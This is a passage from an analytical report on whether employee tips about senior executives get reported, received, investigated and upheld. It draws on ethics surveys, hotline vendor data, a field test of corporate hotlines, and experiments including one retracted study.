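Both reasons are stronger when the suspect is a senior executive. The 2013 survey asked people whether their company held employees at every level accountable. Among non-reporters who thought it did not, 45% gave fear of retaliation from senior leaders as a reason for their silence, compared with 22% of those who thought it did. Witnesses were also more likely to report when they saw top management considering ethics in its decisions (71%) than when they did not (56%). An executive who is committing fraud is unlikely to give employees that impression.

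Junior staff's sense of futility has some basis, since many of the board members who are supposed to act on a tip about the chief executive share their doubts. In a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2020), 32% of junior employees and 34% of board members believed that their organisation tolerated unethical behaviour by senior people or high performers. Two years later the figure for board members was 42%, according to EY (2022). The question covers high performers such as star salespeople as well as senior people, so it does not measure tolerance of misconduct by the chief executive alone.

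The Ethics Research Center concludes that good ethics programmes solve much of this problem. Witnesses reported 84% of misconduct at companies with all six of its signs of an effective programme and 33% at companies with none (or where they weren't sure). But two of the six signs are that employees can question management without fear and that they are willing to seek advice, so a company scores highly partly because its staff already feel able to speak up. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much reporting would rise if a company adopted a better programme.

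### What people say they would do

Experiments with hypothetical cases can also isolate the effect of rank. Researchers randomly assign participants to read one of two versions of the same misconduct story, in which the wrongdoer is either a colleague or the finance chief, and ask how likely they would be to report it. They can vary the reporting channel in the same way, for instance by having an outside firm run the hotline in one version. The weakness of these experiments is that participants risk nothing by saying they would report.

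The 2013 survey covered intentions as well as past behaviour. Among employees who believed their company did not retaliate, 96% said they would report misconduct in future, compared with 78% of those who believed it did. Yet only 63% of people who had seen misconduct had reported it, 15 points below even the lower of those figures.

The comparison is imperfect because the intentions include those of people who have never faced the choice, and some witnesses had a good reason not to report, such as having already fixed the problem themselves. But one would expect people to overstate their willingness to report, and the overstatement could well be larger for a chief executive, since saying you would report a hypothetical boss carries no risk. An experiment may correctly show that a change of channel makes people more willing to report, while greatly overstating how many would do it.

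Intentions may also have different causes from actions. Kaptein (2009), in *From Inaction to External Whistleblowing*, used a broad sample of US workers to study five responses to wrongdoing: doing nothing, confronting the wrongdoer, telling management, calling a hotline and going outside. Measures of the organisation's ethical culture explained 27.5% of the variation in what people said they would do. Most aspects of a good culture were associated with less inaction and more internal reporting. Management's consistency with its standards did not fit that pattern, although in the 2013 survey the perceived ethics of top management was associated with more actual reporting. Answers about hypothetical cases are therefore an unreliable basis for predicting who will report an executive.

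### Who hears the tip first

Very few of these reports start on a hotline. In the 2011 survey, 5% of employees used one for their first report and 9% for a second report of the same misconduct, according to the Ethics Resource Center's *Encouraging Employee Reporting Through Procedural Justice*. If the 5% is a share of those who reported, about 3% of witnesses used a hotline first, since 65% of witnesses reported that year.

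Supervisors receive far more reports. In 2013, 92% of employees who reported misconduct went first to someone inside the company, and 82% told their supervisor at some point. A worldwide figure in another of the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Stat of the Week* (2022) posts is lower, at 45%, partly because it is a share of all witnesses, including those who didn't report.

ACFE's 2026 survey shows the same preference among people who reported a fraud without using a formal channel. Of these, 32% went first to their direct supervisor. No more than 15% went first to any other recipient, so at most 15% went first to a board or audit committee. The data leave out tips that supervisors never acted on, because ACFE counts only finished investigations.

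For most misconduct, a supervisor is a sensible person to report to. He or she knows the people involved, can often stop the problem the same day, and is less intimidating than a stranger on a hotline. These advantages depend on the supervisor having authority over the accused.

A supervisor has no authority to investigate someone further up the same chain of command, and so faces the same dilemma as the employee who reported them. If an accountant tells the financial controller that the finance chief is inventing revenue, the controller's own pay and promotion depend on the finance chief. The normal route upwards leads to the accused, so the controller would have to use the hotline or approach the board, which the accountant could have done directly.

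Each extra person who has to pass a tip on also makes it less likely to get through. If the accountant has a 59% chance of speaking up and the controller has the same chance of passing the information to someone independent, the tip gets through 35% of the time. Adding one more manager in between lowers that to 21%. These percentages are only illustrative, and a controller with a legal duty to report might do better. A supervisor might also mention the allegation to the accused, perhaps just to hear the other side, which would give a dishonest executive time to destroy evidence and work out who talked.

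The surveys count the accountant in this example as having reported, so the 59% reporting rate for senior managers is a poor estimate of how many tips reach someone who could investigate. **Many employees who speak up about an executive may be telling someone who cannot act.** A company can reduce the problem by requiring managers to pass any allegation about a senior officer straight to the audit committee, as long as managers know the rule and trust the committee.

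### What anonymous reports say about fear

Anonymity should help if fear is a large part of the problem, and many reporters choose it. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data for 2025, reporters withheld their names in 55% of cases. The median was 71% for web forms, 50% for phone calls and 3% for other routes, such as conversations with managers.

The 55% figure depends on the design of the channel as well as on how safe people feel, so it may not be the proportion of reporters who are afraid. The gap between web and telephone suggests this, because employees using either channel work for the same kinds of company and have the same kinds of boss. Leaving a box blank is easier than refusing to give a name to someone who asks for it, and people who want to stay anonymous may already prefer the web.

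The differences between types of misconduct are also hard to explain by fear alone. These percentages pool all reports, which is partly why they are lower than the medians:

| Type of report | Anonymous in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Workplace civility | 43% |
| Bribery and corruption | 41% |
| Retaliation | 31% |
| Accounting, auditing and financial reporting | 29% |
| Data privacy | 8% |
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% |

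Among people who reported retaliation, 69% gave their names, even though they have more reason than most to be afraid. They have little choice, since it is difficult to complain anonymously about losing a promotion. The share of accounting reports made anonymously has fallen since 2022, when it was 35%. This could mean that people feel safer or that the most frightened have stopped reporting.

The share of reports made anonymously also varies widely between organisations, from 12% or less in a tenth of them to 84% or more in another tenth. A share near the top of that range is a good reason to ask staff what they are afraid of, but a low share does not show that they feel safe, because NAVEX's figures do not include people who were too frightened to report even anonymously.

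People who report senior executives need anonymity most, but it protects them least. If 200 people work in a warehouse, an anonymous report of theft there could have come from any of them. If the chief executive ordered a false forecast in a meeting with three other people, an anonymous report of it leaves at most three suspects, and the details that make the report credible may identify the author. The reporter can leave those details out, but then the investigator has less information and will need to ask questions. Most systems let anonymous reporters log back in to answer them, but at the median organisation, reporters did so in only 31% of anonymous cases.

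## Whether the report is received and an investigation opened

Large US companies answer most concerns that reach their hotlines. The best evidence is a field test in which Soltes sent companies invented cases of possible misconduct during 2017 and recorded the replies. About one message in ten got no answer in time, and about one company in five had a fault in its hotline. But the cases were mild and involved no one above supervisor, and a company can answer a message without investigating it.

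### Whether the hotline works

Soltes drew 250 companies at random from 685 in two US share indexes, the S&P 500 and the S&P MidCap 400. Their mean market value was $32 billion, about five times the average for all listed companies. He expected this choice to make the results look better, because larger companies are more likely to have a dedicated compliance department.

Soltes phoned each telephone hotline, asked to make an anonymous report and, once someone agreed to take it, said he would call back later. He also followed every web link that the companies gave for reporting. He could not test 19 companies, in some cases because their hotline details were behind a staff login. He found at least one obstacle at 49 of the other 231. That is 21% of the companies tested, or 20% of all 250, the figure in his published article.

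| Obstacle | Times found |
|---|---|
| Link to a vendor's general page, not the company's own reporting page | 20 |
| Incomplete or non-functioning website | 13 |
| Website error | 6 |
| Email bounced back | 4 |
| Disconnected phone line | 2 |
| Other | 8 |

Many of these obstacles would delay a determined reporter but not stop them. Soltes also counted 16 obstacles serious enough to break a channel, such as bounced emails and dead phone lines. These affected at most 16 companies, or 7% of those tested. Adding the 13 incomplete or non-functioning websites, which that count leaves out, raises the upper limit to 29 companies, or 13%. Most companies had both a phone line and a website, so a reporter who found one broken could often try the other. Some staff may also have had newer contact details than the public ones Soltes used.

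A dead phone line blocks tips about clerks and chief executives alike, but faults that reveal the reporter's identity do more damage when the accused is powerful. Soltes found two such faults. One company's "anonymous" email address accepted messages only from identifiable company accounts. At another company, the employee who answered the phone told Soltes it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report.

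Soltes also planned to submit his cases by phone, but gave up after a pilot because the operators' written versions varied so much. One hotline disconnected him after 11 minutes and again after 13, both times while the operator was supposedly finding a PIN that would let him follow up. He could not tell whether this was a coincidence. Four companies used an answering machine or answering service, so they could not ask an anonymous caller questions.

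### What companies replied

Soltes wrote each case as a request for advice and sent it through a website or, failing that, by email. He did not count automatic acknowledgements as replies, and he recorded a case as unanswered if the company closed it without replying or did not reply within two weeks.

| Type of case | What the message described | Answered | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
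| Bribery | A city council member wants to use the company's parking lot for a school event | 90.1% | 5.1 days |
| Financial manipulation | A supervisor suggests delaying payment of invoices to balance the quarter's budget | 92.5% | 4.1 days |
| Harassment | A photo shows a colleague at a white-supremacist rally with a swastika sign | 88.4% | 4.2 days |
| Discrimination | An employee who doesn't drink for religious reasons expects to lose client work | 88.8% | 5.3 days |

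Each percentage is based on 152 to 164 messages. The differences in response rate between the four types are small enough to be due to chance.

The 2018 working paper concluded from these results that people who accuse companies of routinely ignoring allegations are exaggerating. The abstract of the published article drops that conclusion and lists the 10% who did not respond in time as a shortcoming. Both are fair descriptions of the data. The replies averaged 143 words, and a company that wanted a hotline purely for show would be unlikely to write that much.

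The replies themselves were less reassuring. Most companies asked for more information. Of the 46 that gave a definite answer about the parking lot, 52% approved the request and 47% refused it. One company called the request a breach of its anti-bribery policy, while another saw a chance to be a good neighbour. On the invoices, one company wrote that the practice could be financial fraud, and another wrote that there was nothing wrong with it as long as the accounts recorded the debts. Two companies sent the reporter to human resources, although the case concerned accounting.

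Who reads a tip therefore seems to matter a great deal. Soltes found that company characteristics such as size and age explained little about the replies. However, among replies about the invoices, 18% of those signed by a named person called the matter serious, compared with 4% of unsigned ones. People may take more care over a reply that carries their name, or companies may pass the cases that worry them to someone senior enough to sign.

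Some companies did look into the invoices, and one told Soltes, "We spoke to our Corporate CFO regarding your question". When the suspect is a supervisor in accounts payable, consulting the finance chief is sensible. If the finance chief had ordered the delay, the same step would have alerted the accused within days, before anyone had secured the records. **A company's normal, conscientious response to an accounting tip can therefore be exactly the wrong one when the accused is a senior executive.**

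### Why a reply is not an investigation

Soltes did not test accusations against senior executives. The most senior employee in his four cases was a supervisor. When a company's form asked for more detail about the invoices, Soltes answered that senior management did not know about them, so nobody who read his answer had reason to fear that an investigation would implicate senior executives.

The test also could not show whether companies investigate. Harvard's lawyers worried about liability for sending false reports, so Soltes worded the cases to make a costly investigation unlikely without more information, and then never supplied any. The test therefore could not distinguish a company that asked careful questions and would have investigated thoroughly from one that would have asked the same questions and done nothing more. Nor does silence necessarily mean that a company ignored the report.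 Companies with stronger predicted financial controls were more likely to leave the two financial cases unanswered, and Soltes suggests that they may have investigated without needing anything more from the reporter.

Two real cases he cites show that a company can receive hotline reports without investigating them properly. Wells Fargo's hotline received many reports that staff were opening fraudulent customer accounts, and officers did not follow up. At ADT, a home security company, the hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year, but according to its forensic audit manager, nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. More than seven calls, going back two years, concerned a single theft scheme that cost the company more than $100,000. The manager thought that acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

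Records of real tips would be better evidence, especially if they included the rank of the accused. A 2017 Academy of Management study of more than 75,000 hotline reports found that an organisation's response depended on who made the report and who was accused. This is close to the comparison needed, but only the abstract is public, and it doesn't give enough detail to estimate how much protection seniority gives. Some government watchdogs publish investigation rates for complaints about senior officials, but these watchdogs have powers that a compliance department lacks.

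### Cases closed on the day they arrive

Hotline vendors' records suggest that companies may drop some reports without investigating them. In NAVEX's data, organisations closed 15% to 25% of reports within 24 hours in 2025, depending on the broad category of misconduct, down from 25% to 37% in 2024. A day is too short to investigate a serious fraud. The median time to close a case in 2025 was 28 days overall, 40 days for accounting reports and 68 days for bribery and corruption.

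Many of these closures have innocent explanations. Some reports are only questions, which a compliance officer can answer at once. But questions make up 8% of all reports, so they can account for at most about half of the same-day closures. Many of the rest are probably the transfers that NAVEX warns about, in which an officer marks a case closed while another department is still working on it. NAVEX advises hotline managers to keep track of these cases.

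The sharp fall between 2024 and 2025 also points towards record-keeping. It happened in every category, and NAVEX suspects that 2024 was an outlier. It is hard to see why thousands of organisations would suddenly have abandoned many more investigations of every kind and then resumed them a year later.

If a company's records don't distinguish reports transferred to other departments from reports that were dropped, nobody can calculate an investigation rate from those records. Suppose a company receives 100 reports, investigates 80 and closes the other 20 on the first day. Its investigation rate is 80% if it dropped all 20, and 100% if other departments investigated every one.

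This ambiguity matters more for tips about executives, because companies have good reasons to handle them outside the ordinary system. The staff who can open files there may work for the accused, and the board may want an outside law firm to handle the case confidentially. So if a company marks a tip about its finance chief "closed, referred to legal" on the first day, the tip could be with the people best placed to investigate it, or nobody could be looking at it. An auditor or director can find out by asking who received each such case, on what date, and what that person did next. If the company's only record is that somebody closed the case, the board can't tell whether its hotline works for tips about senior people.

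### The retracted study of audit committee members

Nobody should rely on the finding that would best answer how boards treat such tips. It comes from Hunton and Rose (2011), *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats on Investigations*, which described an experiment with 83 experienced audit committee members. Each considered an allegation that corporate executives had committed financial reporting fraud. The experiment varied whether the tip was anonymous and whether it posed a high or low threat to the member's own reputation. Participants then rated the tip's credibility and decided how many resources to devote to investigating it.

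According to the article, audit committee members considered anonymous tips less credible than named ones and gave them fewer resources. They treated tips that threatened their own reputations the same way. This would be alarming, because the law requires audit committees to accept anonymous tips, and the tips they discounted were the ones that most needed their attention.

The *Journal of Management Studies* retracted the article in 2015. Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* reproduces the notice, which cites Bentley University's finding that Hunton fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. Hunton had also generated the data for this article, and he provided no evidence that they were valid when asked. The notice says that nobody can confirm the data, but it does not say that he invented them.

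Rose, the co-author, requested the retraction himself. He told Retraction Watch that he received Bentley's report in July 2014 and, within a day or two, wrote to the editors of every paper he had co-written using data Hunton collected.

People still cite Hunton and Rose's article even though the journal retracted it. In March 2025 EconPapers, a database of economics research, still showed the abstract with no sign of the retraction. Claims that audit committees discount anonymous tips about executives may rest on this study, so their sources are worth checking.

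The retraction removes this experiment's support for the suspicion that audit committees handle such tips poorly, but it is not evidence that they handle them well. The suspicion remains plausible, as it was before 2010. Even with sound data, the study could not have shown that executives get gentler treatment than junior staff, because every participant read about executives.

### How audit executives treat threatening tips

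A similar experiment that did not involve Hunton still stands. In *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*, Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012) recruited 79 heads and deputy heads of internal audit, who often decide whether to investigate. They too read a tip about fraudulent financial reporting, either anonymous or from a named source.

The threat to the participants' reputations depended on how the alleged fraud had happened. In one version, the wrongdoer had exploited substantial weaknesses in the company's internal controls, which reflects badly on the internal auditors who should have found them. In the other, the wrongdoer had got around the controls, which is less obviously the auditors' fault.

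Participants found anonymous tips significantly less credible than named ones. They also found a tip less credible when it implied that internal audit had failed, but allocated more resources to investigating it. In a later experiment in the *Journal of Information Systems*, company directors similarly judged some threatening allegations less credible but gave them more resources.

**The surviving experiments support part of the retracted finding and contradict another part.** Professionals do seem to doubt anonymous tips and tips that would embarrass them. But the main evidence that they also devote fewer resources to embarrassing tips has been retracted, and the remaining evidence suggests the opposite.

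It may seem odd to spend more on a tip one believes less, but it can be perfectly rational. Suppose that p is the probability that a tip is true, B is the benefit to the decision-maker of uncovering the misconduct if it is, and C is the cost of investigating. Investigating is worthwhile if:

p × B > C

An audit executive might think a tip about weak controls has a 40% chance of being true, and a tip about evaded controls a 50% chance. If weak controls could let in many more frauds, the benefit of investigating a true tip (B) might be 20 for weak controls and 10 for evaded controls. The expected benefit is then 8 for the weak-controls tip and 5 for the evaded-controls tip, even though the first is less credible. Another possible explanation is that auditors want a record of diligence in case they later have to explain a failure. Either motive leads to an investigation, but the second might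 lead to one designed to clear the auditor.

The same rule shows why these results may not carry over to a tip about the boss. Suppose exposing a fraud by the finance chief is worth 100 to the company and an investigation would cost it 10. The company should investigate any tip with more than a 10% chance of being true. But the head of internal audit gets only part of that benefit, and is harmed personally if the finance chief controls the department's budget. If exposing the fraud is worth 10 to the audit head and investigating would do 8 worth of damage to his or her prospects, he or she will want to be 80% sure before starting, and few tips are that convincing when they arrive.

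These figures are invented, but they separate two kinds of threat that are easy to confuse. Guthrie and colleagues studied the threat of embarrassment, which an investigator can reduce by being seen to act. When an accused executive can threaten the investigator's job, acting increases that threat. Participants also had no real boss to anger, so being brave was probably easier for them than it would be at work.

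### Doubts about anonymous tips

The doubts about anonymous tips seem more likely to carry over to real cases, because some companies express them openly. Soltes read the codes of conduct of his 250 companies and found that 13% discouraged anonymous reporting. One company warned that it might be difficult or impossible to investigate an anonymous report thoroughly. Others promised to investigate anonymous reports as thoroughly as named ones, but that may be hard to do if the head of internal audit finds anonymous reports less believable from the start.

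Predicted weaknesses in financial controls were more common among companies that discouraged anonymity. Companies with more recent regulatory violations were also more likely to discourage it, from about 10% of those with one violation to 17% of those with three. These companies may want names so that they can resolve problems quickly, or they may prefer not to hear about problems, and the correlation is compatible with both explanations.

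It is reasonable to give anonymous tips somewhat less weight, because an investigator who can't question the source has less to work with. Organisations in NAVEX's data also uphold a smaller share of anonymous reports than of named ones, but that comparison is partly circular. If investigators expect anonymous tips to be weak and spend less time on them, they will confirm fewer, and the lower rate will then seem to justify the expectation.

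A chief executive's close subordinates have the best information and the strongest reasons to hide their names, so an investigator who treats anonymity as a sign of malice or a weak case will tend to dismiss their tips. It would be better to judge whether a tip contains details that someone could check, such as a date, an amount or the name of a document, because bank records are equally good evidence whether or not the person who pointed to them gave a name.

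### Whether false tips crowd out true ones

Making it safer to report might bring in more bad tips, until investigators stop taking tips seriously. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) tested this in a laboratory experiment based on a formal model of whistleblowing. Protecting whistleblowers increased reports of misbehaviour but also brought in unfounded claims. These claims weakened the incentive of the experiment's prosecutors to investigate, so protection deterred less misbehaviour than its supporters would hope.

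This can happen because prosecutors investigate only when a tip is likely enough to be true. Suppose they receive 30 true tips and 20 false ones and cannot tell them apart. Each tip then has a 60% chance of being true, and if an investigation is worthwhile above 50%, they investigate all of them. Now suppose protection brings in 10 more true tips and 40 more false ones. The chance falls to 40%, so prosecutors who apply the same threshold investigate none, even though the number of true tips has risen from 30 to 40.

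Real investigators can ask the reporter a question or check one document before committing to a full investigation. In this example, a quick first check would keep most of the true tips from being dropped. The experiment is a better guide to what happens when an investigator has too many reports and no way to sort them.

Audit committees rarely receive more accounting tips than they can read. The median organisation in NAVEX's data received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, and accounting and auditing matters made up 2.3% of all reports. At those rates, a company with 10,000 employees would receive about 165 reports a year, of which about four would concern accounting. The chair of the audit committee could read all four in an afternoon, so volume is not a good reason for boards to let management filter them first.

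### Who opens a tip about the chief executive

A company that reads every accounting tip would still miss a tip that accuses the chief executive of harassment or of hiding a safety problem. To catch such tips, it has to route reports by the rank of the accused as well as by subject. In *From Hotline to Headline*, an article for company directors, Cherepanova (2026) says boards must make sure their systems can promptly escalate allegations against the chief executive or the executive team. She also recommends clear protocols for investigating them and periodic simulations. This is advice, not evidence that escalation works, but it addresses the right problem, because a director has less to fear from the chief executive than a compliance officer does, even if the allegation would embarrass the director too.

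Routing reports by the rank of the accused can fail if the reporter describes the conduct without naming the person, or chooses "human resources" from a menu. More than 90% of the phone hotlines in Soltes's sample used a vendor, but judging by the replies he received, the companies did most of the investigating themselves. An outside operator therefore gives little protection if the vendor's software sends the report to a general counsel who works for the accused.

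Soltes suggests that the FBI could call a company's hotline before prosecutors decide how much credit to give its compliance programme, and directors could run a similar test themselves. The chief executive would agree in advance to occasional tests, without knowing the dates. An outside lawyer would then submit an invented report naming the chief executive, and the board would record who opened it, who else saw it and how many days it took to reach a director. The lawyer would end the test at that point, so it would take little time away from real cases. If the report reached the chief executive's office first, the board would discover the problem without a real accusation being exposed.

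## How often reports are upheld and what then happens to the accused

The typical organisation upholds 44% of the reports on which it reaches a finding. The main published data do not show whether that rate differs when the accused is a senior executive, and a separate rate for executives would not be enough to show whether organisations protect them. Punishment is better documented. Organisations dismiss about half of the owners and executives whom fraud examiners identify as culprits, compared with three-quarters of ordinary employees.

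### What organisations uphold

The 44% is NAVEX's median for 2025, and the median has stayed between 41% and 46% since 2022. Organisations vary widely, with a tenth upholding 8% of their reports or fewer and another tenth upholding 83% or more. The median varies much less by region, staying between 41% and 45% in all four regions covered by NAVEX's *2026 Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026).

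| Reports in 2025 | Upheld | How NAVEX calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 44% | Median organisation |
| Named | 50% | Median organisation |
| Anonymous | 34% | Median organisation |
| Phone | 33% | Median organisation |
| Web form | 39% | Median organisation |
| Other routes, such as conversations | 60% | Median organisation |
| Misuse or theft of assets | 74% | All reports pooled |
| Accounting, auditing and financial reporting | 46% | All reports pooled |
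| Harassment | 45% | All reports pooled |
| Bribery and corruption | 40% | All reports pooled |
| Discrimination | 32% | All reports pooled |

Organisations uphold named reports more often than anonymous ones, by 16 percentage points, probably because investigators can question the reporter and are less sceptical from the start. But anonymity does not explain the differences between channels. Web reports are more often anonymous than phone reports, yet organisations uphold a larger share of them, perhaps because someone filling in a form has time to look up dates and find documents. Organisations uphold reports made in conversation most often, perhaps partly because managers never log the complaints they dismiss.

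Organisations uphold reports most often when a record or a physical object can settle the question, as with missing stock. Whether a payment was a bribe, or why a manager passed someone over for promotion, depends on what somebody intended. Reports of retaliation also depend on intent, and organisations uphold them least often (16%).

Executives' misconduct is more often the kind that is hard to prove, so reports about them would be upheld less often even if every investigator were fair. Suppose that half the reports about junior staff concern misuse of assets and half concern harassment, while half the reports about executives concern accounting and half concern bribery. At NAVEX's rates, organisations would uphold about 60% of the reports about junior staff and 43% of those about executives.

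The accounting figure is less reliable than it looks, because it fell 15 points in a year, from 61% in 2024. NAVEX's customers received about 54,000 accounting reports in 2025, so chance can't explain the fall, and reporters are unlikely to have become so much less accurate in 12 months. The median organisation's rate for accounting reports was 50% and did not fall, which suggests that a few organisations with many reports lowered the pooled figure.

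Neither number is much use for judging a single company. A company with 10,000 employees might receive four accounting reports a year. If each has a 50% chance of being upheld, the company will, by chance, uphold one or none in nearly a third of years.

### No rate by the rank of the accused

NAVEX does not publish a substantiation rate for reports about senior executives, which is the figure that would help most here. Its software can evidently handle job levels, because the same report breaks down conflict-of-interest disclosures by the discloser's rank: 3.6% came from executives, 34.2% from managers and 58.5% from non-managerial staff. A similar table for people accused of misconduct would be more useful, but NAVEX could produce one only if its customers record the rank of the accused.

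NAVEX, the largest vendor, does not publish a rate by rank, but a competitor such as Safecall or EQS, or a large company reporting on its own hotline, may have done so. A single company's figure would rest on very few cases, though. A company with 10,000 employees might receive 165 reports in a year, and if 2% of them concerned senior executives, that would be about three reports. Publishing the results of three investigations would also come close to identifying the people involved, which gives companies a legitimate reason not to publish them.

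The largest academic study, Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, has the same gap. It covers nearly two million reports that over 1,000 listed US firms received through NAVEX's system between 2004 and 2017. The details they describe include how the reporter found out, how long the conduct had been going on, and whether management allegedly knew about it or took part.

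The last of these is the closest the data come to rank, but it is only a rough measure, since "management" could mean the chief executive or a night-shift supervisor. Stubben and Welch could not have worked out the ranks themselves, because they had no access to what reporters wrote in their own words or to anything that identified the people involved.

The sample also contains few reports about accounting and financial concerns, the kind the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was meant to encourage. They made up 0.7% of reports, or about 14,000, which is roughly one per firm per year if every firm used the system throughout. Personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9%. The accounting share fell after 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act introduced financial rewards for people who report outside their company. Some employees with serious accounting tips may have started taking them to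 the government instead, although the timing alone does not prove it.

### Which reports management believes

In a follow-up study of the NAVEX data, the researchers found that management was 47.7% more likely to substantiate a secondhand report than a firsthand one (*Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). A secondhand report comes from someone who learned of the misconduct without witnessing it.

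In 2018, the inspector general for the US intelligence agencies still told staff that the office could not pass on a disclosure under those agencies' whistleblower law if it was based on secondhand knowledge. The wording has since changed.

Welch offered two possible explanations in Corporate Board Member's *When Lack Of A Red Flag Is A Red Flag*. Witnesses to the most dangerous cases may be too afraid to report them, so a colleague does. Or firsthand reports may include more frivolous complaints, since most people will not bother to report something they only heard about unless it seems serious.

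Later experiments point to a third explanation, which is managers' beliefs about who is reporting. Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024), in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, found that managers suspect firsthand reporters of acting in their own interest, but assume that secondhand reporters pass on a concern only if it is legitimate. These beliefs may account for part of the 47.7%, whether or not secondhand reports are more often true.

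The size of the effect is uncertain. Harvard Business Review (2025) describes secondhand reports from the same period as "nearly twice as likely" to be substantiated, a much larger difference than 47.7%. The two figures may describe the same result, one as a change in probability and the other as a change in odds (the number of reports upheld for each one rejected). If management upholds 33% of firsthand reports and 49% of secondhand ones, the probability is about 48% higher for secondhand reports, but the odds nearly double, from 0.49 to 0.96. The researchers may also have used a different method in the later work.

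Secondhand tips are upheld more often than firsthand ones on average. This is mildly encouraging for tips about executives, because the reporter may well be someone an assistant confided in. A company that requires firsthand knowledge would reject such a tip. But the average comes mostly from personnel complaints about ordinary staff, and a manager who readily believes a secondhand story about a supervisor might still dismiss one about the chief executive as gossip.

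Length is also a poor guide to quality. Welch and Penman (2021) say in *The Value & Storytelling of Compliance Data* that reports containing less information are more likely, on average, to be substantiated. This is not a reason to leave out evidence, since a short report can still include an invoice number and a date, while a long one may be mostly an account of a personal quarrel.

Managers opened the average report six times, which is evidence against the idea that companies keep hotlines only to satisfy the law. NAVEX's *throw out your assumptions about whistleblowing* concludes that the average manager seems to take reports seriously. That is a fair reading, but the count does not show who opened a report or why. It would also rise if a finance chief's deputy kept checking on an inquiry into the finance chief.

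### Whether more reports mean fewer lawsuits

Stubben and Welch's best-known result is that firms with more internal reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in both. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports from their 2018 working paper that an increase of one standard deviation in use of the internal reporting system was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 9.1% less in total settlements. If use follows a bell curve, that increase is the difference between an average firm and one that uses its system more than about five-sixths of firms do. For a firm facing 50 lawsuits, the reduction would be about two. The association was stronger over three years.

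The two main explanations are that reports let managers fix problems before anyone sues, and that well-run firms both encourage reporting and give people less reason to sue. The study controlled for firm size and industry, but those are crude measures of how well a firm is run, so the second explanation probably accounts for some of the effect. The result is still evidence against the common fear that a busy hotline is a sign of a corrupt company. Welch told Corporate Board Member that a company can easily cut its number of reports by changing the phone number and telling nobody.

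Welch also argues that the public has a distorted picture of internal reporting because failures become news while successes stay private. Welch and Penman call the success of internal reporting the "greatest story never told". Penman is NAVEX's chief risk and compliance officer, so she has an interest in saying so, but the point about news coverage is sound, since anyone who knew hotlines only from Enron and Wells Fargo would underrate them.

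None of this shows that hotlines work against the people in charge. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 reports, 10 of them about its executives. It could deal properly with the other 990, avoid many lawsuits as a result, and bury the 10. It would look like a success in this kind of study unless one of the buried reports led to a lawsuit or a fine. **The link between reporting and lawsuits is evidence about how firms handle the great mass of reports, and those are rarely about senior executives.**

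### Why a substantiation rate cannot reveal bias

Suppose somebody did publish a rate for senior executives, and it was the same as for everyone else. It would be natural to conclude that companies treat executives' cases fairly, but that would be a mistake, because the rate depends on how many reports are true as well as on how investigators treat them. Let:

- t be the share of reports that are true;
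- u be the share of true reports that investigators uphold;
- f be the share of false reports that they uphold.

Then:

substantiation rate = t × u + (1 − t) × f

A company knows the rate on the left and none of the three quantities on the right. To keep things simple, assume that investigators never uphold a false report, so f is zero and the rate is just t × u. NAVEX's 34% for anonymous reports then fits very different situations:

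| True reports, out of 100 | Share of true reports upheld | Reports upheld | True reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 85% | 34 | 6 |
| 80 | 42.5% | 34 | 46 |

In the first situation, most anonymous reports are wrong and investigators catch nearly all the real misconduct. In the second, most reports are right and investigators miss more than half of the real misconduct. These results change little if investigators also uphold 5% of false reports. They would then uphold about 78% of true reports in the first situation and about 41% in the second.

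The same problem affects comparisons between ranks. Suppose half the reports about junior staff are true and investigators uphold 88% of the true ones, so the overall rate is 44%. People might be more careful about accusing an executive, so that 80% of those reports are true. If investigators uphold only 55% of the true ones, the rate is again 44%. **The published rates would be identical, even though investigators were nearly four times as likely not to uphold a true report if it was about an executive** (45% against 12%).

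A low rate for executives would be just as hard to interpret. Executives decide on layoffs and bonuses, and angry employees may report decisions that were harsh but broke no rule. If only 30% of reports about executives are true and investigators again uphold 88% of the true ones, the rate is 26%, which would look like favouritism even though the investigators treated both groups the same way.

A company can change its substantiation rate without changing how it investigates. Welch and Penman say that calling the system a "help line" brings in more reports and lowers the rate, presumably because people use a help line for smaller worries. A compliance department could raise its rate by discouraging marginal reports, some of which would be true.

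As long as investigators uphold true reports more often than false ones, the share of true reports they uphold (u) can't be lower than the substantiation rate. A rate of 34% therefore means that they upheld at least 34% of the true reports. This minimum doesn't cover reports that the company never investigated or closed for insufficient information.

To find out more, someone independent has to re-examine the reports that companies rejected. Suppose a vendor's customers investigate 100 reports about executives, uphold 34 and reject 66. Outside lawyers re-examine 22 of the rejected reports, chosen at random, and conclude that 5 were true. That implies about 15 true reports among the 66, so about 49 of the 100 were true and investigators upheld 34 of those, or 69%. This would be an upper estimate, because the lawyers would also miss some true reports, particularly if an executive had destroyed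 the evidence. Repeating the exercise for reports about junior staff would give a figure for comparison.

A single company would have too few cases to do this statistically, but few enough that its board could have an outside lawyer re-read every rejected report that named a senior officer. When a scandal comes out some other way, the board can also search the old files for tips about it. The board would learn more from a rejected tip that turned out to be right than from several years of substantiation rates.

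### What happens after a finding

NAVEX's customers took no action on 13.7% of the reports they upheld in 2025, the lowest share in five years. Inaction sometimes has an innocent explanation, such as the culprit having already left. The accused lost their jobs in 28.8% of upheld accounting cases, down from 33.3% in 2024, and in 41.9% of upheld cases about misuse of assets, down from 51.8%.

Organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees upheld the largest share of reports, a median of 50%, but took no action on 35.9% of the reports they upheld, compared with 10.3% at organisations with 10,000 to 49,999 employees. Small organisations may deal with more problems through unrecorded, informal conversations, or they may find it harder to punish a well-known colleague who would be hard to replace.

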